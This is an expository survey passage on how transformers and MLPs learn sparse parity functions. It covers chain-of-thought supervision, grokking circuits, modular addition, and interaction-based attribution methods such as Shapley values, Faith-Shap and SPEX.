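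For most functions, noise makes a simpler rule the better predictor. For example, when two bits are each flipped with probability 30% and both noisy bits are 1, both original bits were 1 only 49% of the time. The best prediction of the original bits' AND is therefore 0 for every input, so a network that minimizes its error on the noisy data will not learn AND.

Peters and colleagues drew 3,200 random functions of 5 to 8 relevant bits. For each, the best predictor from noisy inputs was no more sensitive than the original function. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed to recover the original function. They did worse at this when the best predictor was much less sensitive than the original. In those cases, though, the best predictor was also more accurate on noisy data, which could explain the failures without a bias toward simplicity.

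To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues built a function for which a much less sensitive rule had nearly the same accuracy on noisy data. Transformers learned the simpler rule, while LSTMs memorized their training examples. When they added a term to the training loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the original function, but only if the reward was suitably strong. This is good evidence that a bias toward less sensitive functions affects what transformers learn, at least for random bits with independent flips and fairly high noise.

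### Transformers and fully connected networks

Paren, who found that more data can lower a transformer's accuracy, also compared transformers with fully connected networks, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), on parity. The table shows the average accuracy of a three-layer transformer on 18-bit inputs, 9 of which are relevant. In one setting, training ran for up to 10,000 steps regardless of the data set's size, with a batch of 256 examples at each step. In the other, the number of steps grew with the data set, so that training used each example about 320 times.

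| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training data | 10,000 steps: new data | 320 uses each: training data | 320 uses each: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 240,000 | not run | not run | 100% | 100% |
| new ones at every step | 50.0% | 50.0% | not run | not run |

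With 10,000 training steps, the transformer memorized the smallest data set and failed to fit the largest ones at all. With 100,000 steps, it learned the parity perfectly from 80,000 examples. The two settings are identical for 8,000 examples, so the difference between 75.7% and 70.5% shows roughly how much the averages vary by chance.

Larger data sets may slow learning even when the number of steps grows with them, though the evidence for this is weaker. With 22 bits, using 240,000 examples instead of 24,000, and ten times as many steps, lowered accuracy on the training data from 90.4% to 77.1% but raised accuracy on new data from 59.7% to 70.2%. The smaller data set is easier to memorize, which may explain some of its higher training accuracy.

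An earlier experiment shows the same effect more sharply. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, trained a four-layer transformer on the parity of 6 bits among 20. It reached perfect accuracy when trained repeatedly on 50,000 examples, but failed with a million. In the successful run, the attention heads gradually concentrated on a few positions while the loss was still flat, but they never concentrated in the failed run.

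The effect may not be specific to attention. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) studies repetition in MLPs and transformers trained on parity, and attributes the faster learning to sampling biases. These are chance correlations that appear in a small data set but vanish when we average over all inputs.

When Paren made some of the labels wrong, MLPs often memorized the errors, while transformers were more likely to find the parity. But transformers did worse on longer inputs. Given new examples at every step, an MLP with about 2,000 parameters reliably learned parities on up to 18 bits, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled with 8 bits.

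The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP in most of the experiments, and a lower learning rate. It also had three forms of regularization that the MLP lacked: weight decay, which shrinks the weights; dropout, which switches off random neurons during training; and a cap on the size of the gradient. Paren repeated some of the transformer runs at the MLP's learning rate and saw the same rise and fall with data set size, but did not test the other differences separately.

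In 2025 Yaomengxi Han and Debarghya Ghoshdastidar proved that a single attention head can efficiently identify the k relevant bits of a parity, while an MLP with an equivalent set of parameters can't. But in Paren's hardest task, which combined five parities of different lengths, MLPs were about ten times more efficient, measured by parameters times training steps. The theorem is asymptotic, so it may not hold for a few dozen bits. Paren suggests that attention may find the relevant bits quickly only when the gradient isn't too noisy, and that more varied data make the gradient noisier. No one has tested this explanation on these networks.

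### Four bits in three steps

A transformer can compute parity in steps with chain of thought. It writes down intermediate results, and each one becomes part of the input for the next step. This replaces one interaction of order k with k − 1 XORs of two bits.

Suppose the input is 10110100 and the hidden set is {1, 3, 6, 8}, so the relevant bits are 1, 1, 1 and 0. With ⊕ for XOR, the model can write:

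- b₁ ⊕ b₃ = 1 ⊕ 1 = 0
- 0 ⊕ b₆ = 0 ⊕ 1 = 1
- 1 ⊕ b₈ = 1 ⊕ 0 = 1

The last line is the parity. The model could also compute b₁ ⊕ b₃ = 0 and b₆ ⊕ b₈ = 1 at the same time and then combine them to get 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. That still takes three XORs but only two rounds. A tree like this takes log₂ k rounds if k is a power of 2.

If the training data include the correct result of every step, the network can learn each step as a separate problem with a leap of 2. With n = 100, the first step requires finding one pair of bits among 4,950. Each later step adds one more written result to choose from, so the three steps have 15,151 candidate pairs in total. Without the written steps, the network would have to find one set of four bits among about 3.9 million.

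The labels for the steps also reveal much of the hidden set. Whoever writes them has to know the set, and the labels for the first step alone are enough to identify two of its bits. This isn't a problem for the parity of all the bits, because every bit is included and no set is hidden. The model can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on.

Each of these steps depends on just two values, the previous result and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays at 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin's bound therefore no longer implies a steep minimum. They trained a transformer to write parities this way and found that its minima stayed flat even for strings of around 300 bits.

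### What the training has to supervise

Kim and Suzuki arrange the XORs in a tree and study a one-layer transformer with a single attention head. The average of two ±1 values is ±1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ, so a fixed function after the head turns this average into their product. The head only has to learn which two positions to average at each step.

The training signal comes from multiplying the correct result of a step by the values at two earlier positions. If those positions hold the step's two inputs, the product is 1 on every example. For other pairs, the product is usually random, and its average over N examples is only about 1/√N. With somewhat more than n² examples, a single update directs nearly all the attention to the correct positions. This proof uses teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct results of earlier steps during training instead of its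 own.

Without teacher forcing, early mistakes make the later steps useless for learning. Kim and Suzuki solve this with a filter that sets later steps to zero until the earlier ones produce informative results. With the filter, learning takes log₂ k updates. The filter tests the earlier steps on extra random inputs, which need no labels, but the loss still includes the correct result of every step on the original data.

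The experiments used 100,000 examples of 64 bits. With 32 relevant bits, a transformer trained only on final answers learned nothing. A transformer trained on every step, but without teacher forcing or the filter, got many of the early steps right, but its final answers were no better than chance. With either one added, the transformer solved the task. In these experiments, it needed labels for the steps, but the labels alone were not enough.

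Wen and colleagues study how many examples a transformer needs to learn the parity of k bits among n when k is slightly smaller than n. They prove that a one-layer transformer can represent such parities without written steps, but that learning them takes a number of examples exponential in k. With written steps and teacher forcing, about n examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The exponential bound assumes that training has limited memory and passes over the data only a fixed number of times, and their experiments show that the number of passes matters. On the parity of 6 bits among 20, most of their transformers learned without written steps from 10,000 examples when they could repeat them up to 1,000 times, while 5 passes were enough with written steps.

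When every example was new, the difference was much larger. On 100-bit inputs, a transformer with one layer and one head failed to learn parities of 4 or more bits from 10 million examples without written steps. With steps, it learned every parity tested, from 20 relevant bits up to all 100.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) gives upper bounds on a transformer's error on the parity of all n bits. The bound grows linearly with n if the model writes steps and exponentially if it doesn't. The linear bound requires training data that include the parity of the first i bits for every i. Both bounds assume an idealized training method that fits the data perfectly and finds weights at least as small and a minimum at least as flat as those of a hand-built transformer.

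In experiments on functions with terms of order 1 to 5, trained networks easily met this condition. Networks failed to learn higher-order terms, so the condition is untested for long parities without steps. An upper bound that grows exponentially also doesn't prove that the actual error grows exponentially.

Supervised training compares a model's output with a correct one. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write its own steps and rewards good results. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, compare the two for parity, AND and OR in a one-layer transformer. For the tree of XORs, they get these results:

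| Training method | Feedback | Earlier steps during training | Learning of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with teacher forcing | correct result of every step | correct ones | all steps at once |
| Supervised, without teacher forcing | correct result of every step | the model's own | one round per update |
| Reinforcement learning | reward for every step | the model's own | all steps at once |
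| Reinforcement learning | reward for the final answer only | the model's own | almost no signal |

The two middle rows differ because a step that follows a mistake is scored differently in each. In the four-bit example, suppose the model writes 1 instead of 0 for b₁ ⊕ b₃. The supervised target for the second step is still 1, the correct result for the original input. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for writing 0, because the XOR of its own first result with b₆ is 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. It can therefore learn to compute an XOR correctly from a wrong starting value, before it gets the first step right. If the reward instead used the results for the original input, as in supervised training, reinforcement learning could proceed one round at a time too.

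Lyu and colleagues build part of the solution into the model by letting each round attend only to the results of the previous round. Unlike Kim and Suzuki, they don't need extra inputs or a filter for supervised training without teacher forcing.

Supervising the steps also helps with functions other than parity. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) proves a similar gap for the AND and OR of a fixed fraction of the input bits. A single attention head learns them in one update with teacher forcing, but no polynomial-time method can train the same model from inputs and final answers alone.

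Like ordinary labels, rewards for final answers fail on parity because their average hardly depends on which hidden set is the right one. Lyu and colleagues prove that the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden set has a mean square of at most a constant divided by the number of possible sets, which is 2ⁿ if any subset is possible. This bound is an average over all hidden sets for a given model, so it doesn't rule out that final rewards work for a model that already sometimes writes useful steps for the right set.

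## What does a network that has learned parity look like inside?

A network that learns parity from a fixed set of examples often fits those examples first. Its accuracy on new inputs stays near 50% for a while, then jumps to 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in small transformers trained on arithmetic tables. In the paper's clearest example, a transformer trained on half of all divisions modulo 97 fit nearly all of its training examples within 1,000 steps, but took almost a million steps to do as well on the other half.

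The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank and mostly disappeared with large training sets. With weight decay, the transformers needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training.

The delay for parity is usually shorter, but the networks are simple enough to examine neuron by neuron.

### From a thousand neurons to six or eight

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on the parity of k = 3 bits among n = 40. They used N = 1,000 examples, although about 20 are enough to identify the right three bits. They trained it using SGD with weight decay and hinge loss, which is zero for any example whose output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. They repeated the experiment five times with new training data and starting weights.

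To find the neurons that mattered, they ranked the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed them from the smallest up, stopping just before the network's answer changed on any of a chosen set of inputs. They called the remaining neurons the active subnetwork. Because this procedure compares the reduced network with the full one, not with the correct labels, it also works on a network that hasn't yet learned the parity.

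While the network fit its training data but did not yet generalize to new inputs, the active subnetwork was orders of magnitude larger than at the end. It shrank sharply as accuracy on new inputs jumped. In the five runs, it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

Merrill and colleagues then traced the neurons of the final subnetwork back through training and compared them with all the other neurons and with a random group of the same size. The three groups had similar average weights until shortly before the jump, when the final subnetwork's weights began to grow rapidly and the rest slowly decayed. The weights of many neurons that had dominated while the network was fitting its training data shrank almost to zero. After the jump, the small subnetwork alone reproduced the full network's answers on the test inputs, while the remaining neurons did so less and less well.

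They describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalizes poorly and a sparse one that generalizes well. Part of the pattern follows from the method, since the final subnetwork consists of the neurons with the largest weights at the end of training. The timing is more informative, because these neurons' weights began growing just before accuracy jumped. The experiment didn't intervene on the weights during training, so it can't establish that their growth caused the jump.

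Weight decay plausibly explains why the sparse subnetwork prevails. Once the hinge loss is close to zero, weight decay is the main force on the weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) cites an explanation based on efficiency, in which a circuit that generalizes produces larger outputs from weights of the same total size, so weight decay favors it. In the parity task, a neuron that responds to one setting of the three relevant bits helps classify about 125 of the 1,000 training examples. A neuron that relies on accidental patterns in the other 37 bits probably helps with far fewer.

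### Three circuits for three bits

A simple circuit for parity has one neuron for each possible setting of the relevant bits. For the setting (a₁, a₂, a₃), where each a is +1 or −1, the neuron computes

ReLU(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ − 2).

The weighted sum is 3 if all three bits match the setting and at most 1 otherwise, so the neuron outputs 1 if they match and 0 if not. Its output weight is the parity of its setting, a₁a₂a₃. Exactly one of the eight neurons is active on any input, so the network outputs the correct parity. For k bits, the same circuit subtracts k − 1 instead of 2 and needs 2^k neurons. It resembles disjunctive normal form in logic, a list of complete descriptions joined by "or".

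Merrill and colleagues also give a circuit with six neurons. It keeps the four neurons for settings with parity +1 and gives each an output weight of 10. Two broader neurons with output weights of −1 replace the other four:

- ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃ − 9), which can be active only if x₃ = +1
- ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃ − 9), which can be active only if x₃ = −1

Each broad neuron is active on both negative-parity settings with its value of x₃, and on one positive-parity setting. On that positive-parity setting it subtracts 3, but the matching neuron adds 10, so the output is still positive.

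The smallest of these circuits has four neurons and uses only the sum X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which determines how many of the bits are −1. Its output is h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ − h₄, where h₁ to h₄ are the activations of the four neurons.

| X | h₁ = 1 | h₂ = ReLU(X − 1) | h₃ = ReLU(X + 1) | h₄ = ReLU(−X − 1) | Output | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
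| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The trained networks had 6 or 8 active neurons, from which Merrill and colleagues speculate that they use some version of the six-neuron or eight-neuron circuit. They base this on the number of neurons rather than the weights, and other circuits can have the same sizes. For example, splitting two neurons in the four-neuron circuit into identical pairs, with half the original output weight on each copy, also gives six neurons. A five-neuron circuit is also possible, with an output weight of 2 on each of the four positive-parity neurons and −1 on a constant neuron.

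For a different kind of network, the form of the circuit follows from a theorem. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, study one hidden layer of neurons with the nonlinear function z^k. They look for the weights with the largest margin, which is the smallest lead of the right answer over the wrong one when the total size of the weights is fixed. If the network has at least 2^(k−1) neurons, every active neuron in a maximum-margin solution has weights of equal magnitude on all k relevant bits and zero on all the others. For k = 3, four neurons are enough:

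(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ − (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)³ − (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)³ − (−x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ = 24x₁x₂x₃.

The best solutions under very weak weight regularization approach the maximum margin, but gradient descent may not find them. In an experiment with n = 10 and k = 4, gradient descent came close to the predicted margin, and the neurons with the largest weights had the predicted form. The theorem uses a particular measure of weight size and doesn't cover ReLU neurons, so we can't use it to determine which circuit Merrill and colleagues' networks contain.

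### What happens when we remove a neuron

The eight-neuron circuit is small, and each neuron has a simple description. But none of the neurons computes a partial parity such as x₁x₂, and none corresponds to a single input. The neuron for the setting (+1, +1, +1), for example, computes

(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)/8 = (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)/8.

One of the eight neurons contains the constant, all three single bits, all three pairs and the full parity in equal amounts. The other seven contain the same products with different signs. When the output layer combines all eight, everything except x₁x₂x₃ cancels.

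If we remove this neuron, the output becomes 0 on one of the eight settings and stays correct on the other seven. The coefficient of the parity falls from 1 to 7/8, and every other product gets a coefficient of −1/8. The damaged network therefore has single-bit effects that the intact network didn't have. Someone studying the circuit by removing neurons could mistake these effects for part of the original computation.

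If we instead remove an input by setting all the weights on x₁ to zero, no neuron's weighted sum can exceed 2, so every neuron outputs 0 on every input. The circuit has no separate contribution from x₁ that we could remove to leave the parity of x₂ and x₃.

A linear probe can also mislead here. The product x₁x₂ is a weighted sum of the eight neurons, with a weight of a₁a₂ on each, so a probe trained to find it would succeed perfectly even though the circuit never uses that product. With different output weights, the same eight neurons could compute any other function of the three bits.

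### Circuits for longer parities

A circuit with one neuron per setting quickly becomes too large to read as k grows. The four-neuron circuit counts bits, and its general version needs k + 1 neurons. A deeper network could instead compute parity with the tree of XORs that a transformer can write out in steps, using two neurons for each XOR, or 2(k − 1) in total.

| Relevant bits k | One neuron per setting | Counting circuit | Tree of XORs | Hidden layers in the tree |
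|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 17 | 30 | 4 |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 33 | 62 | 5 |

The counting circuit is the smallest, but the tree is easier to take apart because each pair of its neurons computes the XOR of two earlier results. If we remove the two neurons that compute b₁ ⊕ b₂, that result becomes 0 and the network outputs the XOR of all the other bits.

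Training on final answers does not push the network toward the tree of pairwise XORs, because the XOR of any pair of bits is uncorrelated with a longer parity. So how a network splits up a parity depends on its training as well as on the function.

### Modular addition becomes readable in another basis

Modular addition is the best-understood case of grokking, and a network that learned it turned out to use a simple method despite looking complicated. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The transformer soon fit the training data, but it became accurate on other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through that data.

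The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, and its raw weights don't show an obvious rule. Nanda and colleagues rewrote the weights as sums of sine and cosine waves over the numbers 0 to 112 and found almost all of the relevant structure in five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

At frequency f, the network represents a number a as the angle 2πfa/113 on a circle. It adds the angles of a and b with the standard trigonometric identities, which turn products of sines and cosines into the sine and cosine of the sum. Its score for each possible answer c is then approximately a weighted sum, over the five frequencies, of

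cos(2πf(a + b − c)/113).

Each cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, but at any single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35, so adding the cosines across frequencies rules it out.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. This evidence is stronger than the parity study's because it covers the weights, the activations and the effects of interventions.

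Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to study what happens before accuracy jumps. They found that the network first memorizes its examples and then gradually builds the circuit, much like the hidden progress in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments. Accuracy jumps later, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution.

The network for modular addition spreads its computation over many neurons, but it is simple in that most of them use only one frequency. Counting active neurons would not reveal this. The eight-neuron parity circuit is simple in that it has few neurons, but a Fourier expansion of single neurons would make it look complicated, because each neuron contains every product of the relevant bits.

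The choice of waves also matters. Earlier work on modular multiplication found that networks used nearly all frequencies and seemed to have no simple method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to using waves that suited addition but not multiplication. For any prime, there is a number whose powers give every nonzero number modulo that prime, and multiplying two of these powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. With waves over the exponents instead of the numbers, the weights are sparse again and show that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

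### How much of the circuit comes from the training method?

Later experiments changed the training method to test whether grokking needs a long delay or a small circuit. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) repeated the parity task of Merrill and colleagues with 20 runs per configuration. With ordinary training, the network reached perfect accuracy on the training data after 70 epochs (passes through the data) and on the test data after 137.

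Leon then added two mechanisms. The first keeps only the 35% of the first layer's connections with the largest weights and updates this selection every ten epochs. The second adjusts each neuron's threshold so that it is active neither too often nor too rarely. With both, the network reached perfect test accuracy after 22 epochs, only three epochs after it fit the training data, and had about seven active neurons on average. Each mechanism alone helped less. The network reached perfect test accuracy after 43 epochs with only the first and after 69 with only the second.

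This is evidence that sparsity helps the network find the parity. It is less clear whether sparsity helps by ending a competition between two groups of neurons, because removing connections also removes many of the irrelevant inputs that a neuron could use to memorize examples.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, explain the delay without reference to subnetworks. The gradient for a layer is a matrix that is typically much larger in some directions than in others. Ordinary training moves quickly in the directions where the gradient is large, which can be enough to fit the training data, and slowly in those where it is small, which may be necessary to generalize. Their method keeps the directions but makes the gradient equally large in all of them.

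They tested it on parities of 2 bits among 400, 3 among 100 and 4 among 50. In all three cases, the long plateau shrank to a few epochs. But their proof covers only a simple linear model, and they didn't examine the circuits that the parity networks learned.

Sager and colleagues directly tested whether a network has to end up with a small circuit. Normally, some neurons receive much smaller gradients than others, and weight decay then shrinks their weights until the neurons are nearly unused. To prevent this, they rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in the first hidden layer, without changing the gradients' directions. They then measured how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over the layer, with 100% meaning that all neurons have equally large outgoing weights.

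For the parity of 3 bits among 20, with about 2,000 training examples, this measure rose from 15% to 96%. Test accuracy was 100% either way, so the training method produced the small circuit even though the task did not require it. These networks generalized without a delay, so the parity experiment provides no evidence about grokking.

In Sager and colleagues' experiments on modular addition, ordinary training spread the computation over nearly the whole layer when the network first fit the training data. The computation then became concentrated in fewer neurons before test accuracy rose, as Merrill and colleagues describe. With equal gradients, the network still grokked, but it used the equivalent of 254 of its 256 neurons instead of 154. It used the same method, based on angles and frequencies, and its test accuracy was about two percentage points lower. So a shrinking circuit often accompanies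 grokking but isn't necessary for it, at least in modular addition. Sager and colleagues checked the method only for that task, so it is unknown whether the larger parity networks contain many copies of a small circuit or something else.

Networks trained by the same method can also learn different circuits. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report the parity of the bits they had read so far, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the hidden units that stored the parity, the researchers ran each network on two sequences and copied the activations of a chosen set of units from the first run into the second. If the second run then continued from the first sequence's parity, those units stored the parity.

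A test of every possible set of units showed that the smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In ten networks, the size of this set changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

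## Why do scores for single inputs miss an interaction?

Attribution explains a network's output by scoring how much each input contributed to it. Many attribution methods remove some of the inputs, run the network again and measure how much the output changes, without examining the weights or neurons. Scoring inputs individually works when each has a separate effect, but an interaction depends on several inputs together, so dividing it among them loses information.

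### Three ways to score three bits

When all three bits are +1, their parity x₁x₂x₃ is 1. We remove a bit by replacing it with its average, 0, so the parity is 0 whenever at least one bit is missing.

We can score a bit by starting with all three removed and revealing only that bit. The output stays at 0, so each bit scores 0. We could instead start with the full input and remove only that bit. The output falls from 1 to 0, so each bit scores 1, and the scores add up to 3.

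The Shapley value is a compromise from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. We reveal the bits one at a time in every order, and a bit's score is the average change in the output when we reveal it. For three-bit parity, only revealing the last bit changes the output. Each bit comes last in two of the six orders, so each scores 1/3.

The average of the bits, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, has the same Shapley values as the parity. Its output on this input is also 1, and revealing a bit always adds 1/3. But the parity is a pure interaction, while the average has no interactions. If x₁ changes to −1, the parity drops to −1, while the average drops only to 1/3.

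The other two methods have a similar problem. Removing one bit at a time gives the parity the same scores as the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and revealing one bit at a time gives it the same scores as a constant. With all three methods, any set of three scores fits some sum of separate effects, so the scores alone can't show that the bits interact. If we also know the output, we can see that three scores of 0 or three scores of 1 don't add up to it. This check doesn't work for Shapley values, because they always add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output with everything removed.

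### Giving the interaction its own score

To keep the missing information, we need the output for every combination of kept and removed inputs. Let v(S) be the output when we keep the inputs in S and remove the rest. This is a set function, and it has an exact expansion into interactions. The term for a set S is

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} v(T),

where T runs over all subsets of S, including S itself and the empty set. Game theorists call I(S) a Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians call it a Möbius coefficient. It measures what the complete set contributes beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. For all three bits, it is

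v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) − v(∅).

For the parity, this is 1, because every term after the first is 0. For the average, it is 1 − 3 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 − 0 = 0.

| Bits kept | Parity: output | Parity: dividend | Average: output | Average: dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any one | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| any two | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
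| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The dividends of all subsets of S add up to v(S), so the expansion loses no information. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the inputs in its set. A bit's score of 1/3 is therefore one third of a three-way dividend in the parity, but the bit's own dividend in the average.

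### Indices that stop at pairs

The full expansion has 2ⁿ terms, so researchers often set a maximum order. They then have to decide what to do with interactions above it. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, compare five interaction indices that do this differently. Their formulas give these scores for the three-bit parity when the maximum order is 2:

| Index | Each bit | Each pair | Sum of the six scores |
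|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4, plus a constant of 1/8 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average the joint effect of a set of inputs over selections of the other inputs. The Banzhaf index gives every selection equal weight, while the Shapley index gives each selection size equal weight. Both count the same three-way interaction once for each pair of inputs and again for each single input, so their scores don't add up to the output.

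The Shapley–Taylor index uses the dividends for all orders below the maximum and assigns everything else to the maximum order. The two "Faith" indices use least squares to choose the scores whose sums best match v(S) over all subsets. Faith-Shap also requires an exact match when all inputs are present and when none are, which is why it gives single bits negative scores. If only pairs had scores, each would have to be 1/3, which would predict an output of 1/3 when we keep two bits, although the true output is 0. Scores of 1/2 for pairs and −1/6 for single bits reduce that prediction to 1/6.

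All five indices show a three-way interaction as a set of pairwise ones. If we raise the maximum order to 3, the last three indices give the triple a score of 1 and everything else 0.

The choice of index can also matter when the interactions are pairwise. In an example by Tsai and colleagues, a group of two or more people earns 1 for each member and loses 0.2 for each pair of members, because some pairs don't cooperate. One person alone earns 0, and so does the full group of 11, since 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. The Shapley–Taylor index therefore gives every person and every pair a score of 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the actual values of 1 and −0.2.

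### Searching hundreds of words

Calculating every dividend takes 1,024 runs of the network for 10 inputs and about 10³⁰ for 100 inputs. Even if we consider only interactions among five or fewer inputs, 100 inputs give 79 million sets to check. A search becomes practical if only a few interactions are large, which researchers call the sparsity assumption.

SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, makes this assumption about the Fourier expansion of the set function, in which each term is a parity of kept and removed inputs. It chooses its masks (the patterns of removed inputs) so that the Fourier coefficients add up in 256 groups. If a group contains just one large coefficient, SPEX can work out which inputs it involves. Switching a few chosen inputs between kept and removed in every mask changes the coefficient's sign if its set contains an odd number of them. Each switch gives one parity equation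 about the unknown set, much like an example in Gaussian elimination. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so SPEX can still identify the set when a few signs are wrong.

For 100 inputs, this takes about 20,000 runs, and the number grows only with the logarithm of n. The code is set up for interactions of up to about five inputs, so SPEX isn't a good test of whether larger ones exist.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on sentiment classification with DistilBERT and question answering with Llama-3.2-3B, using texts with up to about 1,000 inputs. For each text, they drew 10,000 new random masks and measured fidelity by R², the share of the variance in the model's output across those masks that the explanation accounts for. On long texts, SPEX improved fidelity by up to 20% over single-input scores. In one question with 128 sentences of context, the largest three-way interaction was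 among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

GPT-4o mini made a mistake on a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track and there is no reason to pull the lever. The model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. Shapley-based scores attributed this mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

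ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same fidelity. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full set of trees in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

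| Task | Model | Inputs per example | Runs per example, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie review sentiment | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 16,000–37,000 |
| Questions about several articles | Llama-3.1-8B | 64–128 sentences | 3,000–7,000 |
| Questions about one paragraph | Llama-3-8B | 256–512 words | 16,000–37,000 |
| Matching images to captions | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words | 2,800–4,400 |

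Across these tasks, fidelity was about 15% to 25% higher than with the best fit of single-input effects. The method can also treat internal parts of a network, such as attention heads, as the inputs.

ProxySPEX saves runs by relying on the staircase-like pattern of interactions in these models. A decision tree grows by repeatedly splitting on the single input that most improves its predictions. If the output is a pure parity of kept and removed inputs, no single input improves the predictions, so there is no basis for choosing the first split. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, the trees did worse on functions that had a few large terms but lacked the staircase-like pattern.

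A high R² can also mislead. A random mask removes about half of the inputs, so the score mostly reflects how the model handles damaged text. In the three-bit example, the parity's output is 1 for one mask and 0 for the other seven. The best fit of single-bit effects has an R² of 0.43 over these masks, although single bits explain none of the parity's variance over real inputs. Adding up Shapley values to predict the output gives an R² of −0.9, which is worse than always predicting the mean. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that "faithfulness" doesn't fully specify what to measure, so researchers should justify their choice of measure for each use.

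### AND and OR interactions

In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), Ren, Li and colleagues in Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that a few interactions explain the outputs of many kinds of trained network. They treat these interactions as symbolic patterns that the network has learned.

The group calls a Harsanyi dividend an AND interaction, because it contributes to the output only if all the inputs in its set are present. Later work adds OR interactions, which contribute if at least one input is present. Without OR interactions, describing a network that recognizes the sky from any one of ten blue patches would take 1,023 AND interactions.

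In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) tested image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They usually chose ten inputs per example, which gives 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions. Between 10 and 79 of these were large on average, depending on the model. The 100 largest reproduced the outputs on all the masks with an R² of 0.997.

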